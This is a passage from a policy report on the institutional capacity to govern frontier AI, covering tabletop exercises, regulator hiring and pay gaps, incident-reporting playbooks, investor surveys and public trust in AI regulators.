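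The designers' choices influenced these results. The European scenario gave the government no reliable way to assess the model on its own, so it is unsurprising that officials relied on the developer. The exercises also drew on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which lists unequal access to information among the main obstacles for policymakers, so the exercises and the report are weaker as independent evidence. In the American exercises, fictional staff presented players with options, which may have steered the discussion. Unlike the laboratory games with students, none of the exercises had a comparison group.

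They are more useful for finding out what officials lack. The Medicare breach supports them on that point, because Australia really did depend on what OpenAI chose to disclose and when.

The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day event for 14 technology executives in April 2026 that was meant to speed up the army's use of AI agents, not restrain it. Finance ministries also want to hold exercises. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that in October the G7 said it would run some on AI risks to the financial system, but had not set a date.

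### Words, timetables and secrets

People from different fields can use the same word and mean different things. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that experts don't agree on what AGI is, although it is the subject of their exercises. The European officials had no agreed point at which a run of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, and they spent time on that question that they could have spent responding. The same difficulty exists inside companies. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) examines a start-up where one employee, largely alone, had been translating legal requirements into technical language for the developers while the company was under pressure to launch products.

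According to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Britain's AI Security Institute gets early access to some frontier models, but testing tends to lag behind deployment, and some risks appear only once people are using a system. A regulator that waits for complete results will often be judging a model already on sale.

Secrecy makes the problem hard to study. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the concerns of American state policymakers with those of researchers, but it infers the policymakers' views from committee reports, partly because state officials are difficult to recruit for interviews. Companies have also restricted what their staff can say. In May 2024 OpenAI dropped terms under which departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI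 and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns in public.

Trust can make up for some of the difficulty of working across fields. *Regulating Reality* (2025), an interview study of how people govern AI-generated media, found that trust among the participants was critical. The interviewees were ten policymakers, six from North America and four from Europe, and people who had worked with the Partnership on AI. However, the policymakers were recruited through a chain of referrals, which tends to find people who already get on.

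### Investors without a way to judge AI risk

Many venture capitalists believe that responsible AI helps companies succeed financially, but few think their own firms assess AI risk well. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) covers 56 investors who responded between September 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 73% believed that companies with stronger data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. Only 14% rated their own firm's assessment of AI risk as good, and fewer than half included responsible AI in their checks before investing, according to UK Private Capital (2026).

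The sample is so small that 14% is about eight people. Johannes and Hannah, writing for the survey's organiser, Reframe Venture, asked newsletter readers for more responses after the first 50; they hoped for 100 and got six more. The organisers promote responsible investment, so the respondents were probably sympathetic and the 73% may well be too high. The 14% is more believable, since investors who care about the subject had little reason to understate their own abilities.

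*Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) reports an earlier survey of American and European institutions that invest in venture funds. Of these institutions, 75% considered the harm that data and AI technology does to others a significant long-term investment risk. If the funds can't assess that risk, the institutions' concern is unlikely to reach a developer.

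### Pay, and who moves where

Governments have trouble hiring people who can check developers' claims. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compared base pay for senior technical staff.

| Employer | Base pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 |
| AI companies' European offices | $241,000–422,000 |

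The lowest company salary is more than twice the highest AI Office salary. EU officials pay little tax, which narrows the gap, but many company employees also receive shares, which widens it.

According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the office had just over 125 staff for more than 100 responsibilities in autumn 2025, and it still had no lead scientific adviser, although applications had closed the previous December. Recruitment took months, and some applicants accepted other jobs while they waited. Britain's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff, some 90 of them technical, and had hired at least two people away from the AI Office that year.

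Pay is only part of the explanation. The British institute started with more than twice the money and avoided much of the usual civil service procedure. It could hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, whereas the AI Office may employ only EU citizens. The AI Office has legal power over frontier models but struggles to hire, while the British institute has the experts but cannot block a release.

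The United States has similar problems. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a warning about "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" and attributes the shortage to uncompetitive pay. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also cites burdensome hiring rules.

Hiring from companies fills gaps but puts a regulator's independence at risk. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (2025) draws on 19 interviews in Tokyo with officials and with executives involved in hiring them. The interviewees often said that former officials were valued for their connections and access, not for technical skill, and that the prospect of a later company job was one of the few ways left to attract talented people to the civil service. Although Japan's ministries are not AI regulators, AI regulators would face the same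 dilemma, because a strict ban on moving to industry would protect their independence but make their recruitment problem worse.

### Remedies people have tried

Temporary posts are the most common answer. In December 2025 the US government announced a Tech Force of about 1,000 technologists who would work in federal agencies for up to two years. Private companies would supply some of the managers and consider participants for jobs afterwards. The America First Policy Institute proposes adding a reserve that would let specialists help the government without leaving their careers. These schemes bring in knowledge quickly, but people who expect to work for an AI developer in two years may be reluctant to upset developers. Private funding raises a related concern. Politico reported in October 2023 that a fellowship backed by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, was paying for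 AI specialists in congressional offices. A fellowship could avoid some of these conflicts by recruiting from companies that use AI but don't develop it, much as the ozone panels drew on engineers from firms that bought CFCs.

Within a company, a small change can help a little. The start-up's governance officer added a 90-minute workshop to a strategy meeting the developers were already attending. According to *Engaged AI Governance*, the workshop led others to share a concern that had been one person's burden. But nobody got more time for the work, and the officer remained responsible for compliance.

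Shared procedures for reporting incidents have gone further. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, brought together more than 50 AI experts from governments and companies for a four-hour simulated incident, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). A second exercise tested a draft playbook on what to share and with whom, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*, and the agency published the playbook in January 2025. The playbook is a rare case of an exercise leading to something people can use, though sharing under it is voluntary.

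The following month, the OECD proposed a common format with 29 criteria for AI incident reports. Even so, the Paris Peace Forum (2026) argued in July that governments still lacked evidence of how much AI adds to cyberattacks, because each group sees only part of an attack. Most effort had gone into testing models before release. A shared format would let investigators combine what a developer, a victim and a police force each know, if all three fill it in.

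### Public support for rules and for institutions

Most people surveyed want AI regulated, but they disagree about who should regulate it. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted in late 2024 and early 2025, 70% thought regulation was necessary and about three-quarters wanted international laws.

In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 53% the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. The United States and China, the two least trusted, have nearly all the leading AI developers. Trust in people's own governments ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece.

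Americans also support oversight of AI but don't agree on whom to trust with the technology. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. Of these, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at least 6 out of 10. When asked whom they would trust most with such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Multinational and public-private partnerships came next, ahead of private firms and the US government.

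Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" mostly as a lack of opinion, but it could equally mean that people distrust everyone on the list. The question also asked who should "manage and operate" the systems, and someone might want an international body to inspect OpenAI's models without wanting it to run them.

Attitudes to China complicate any appeal for public support. Each extra point of support for monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%, other things being equal. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14% and private firms by about 11%. The survey did not mention what a multinational body would cost or whether China would be a member. Support might change considerably if an opponent raised either issue.
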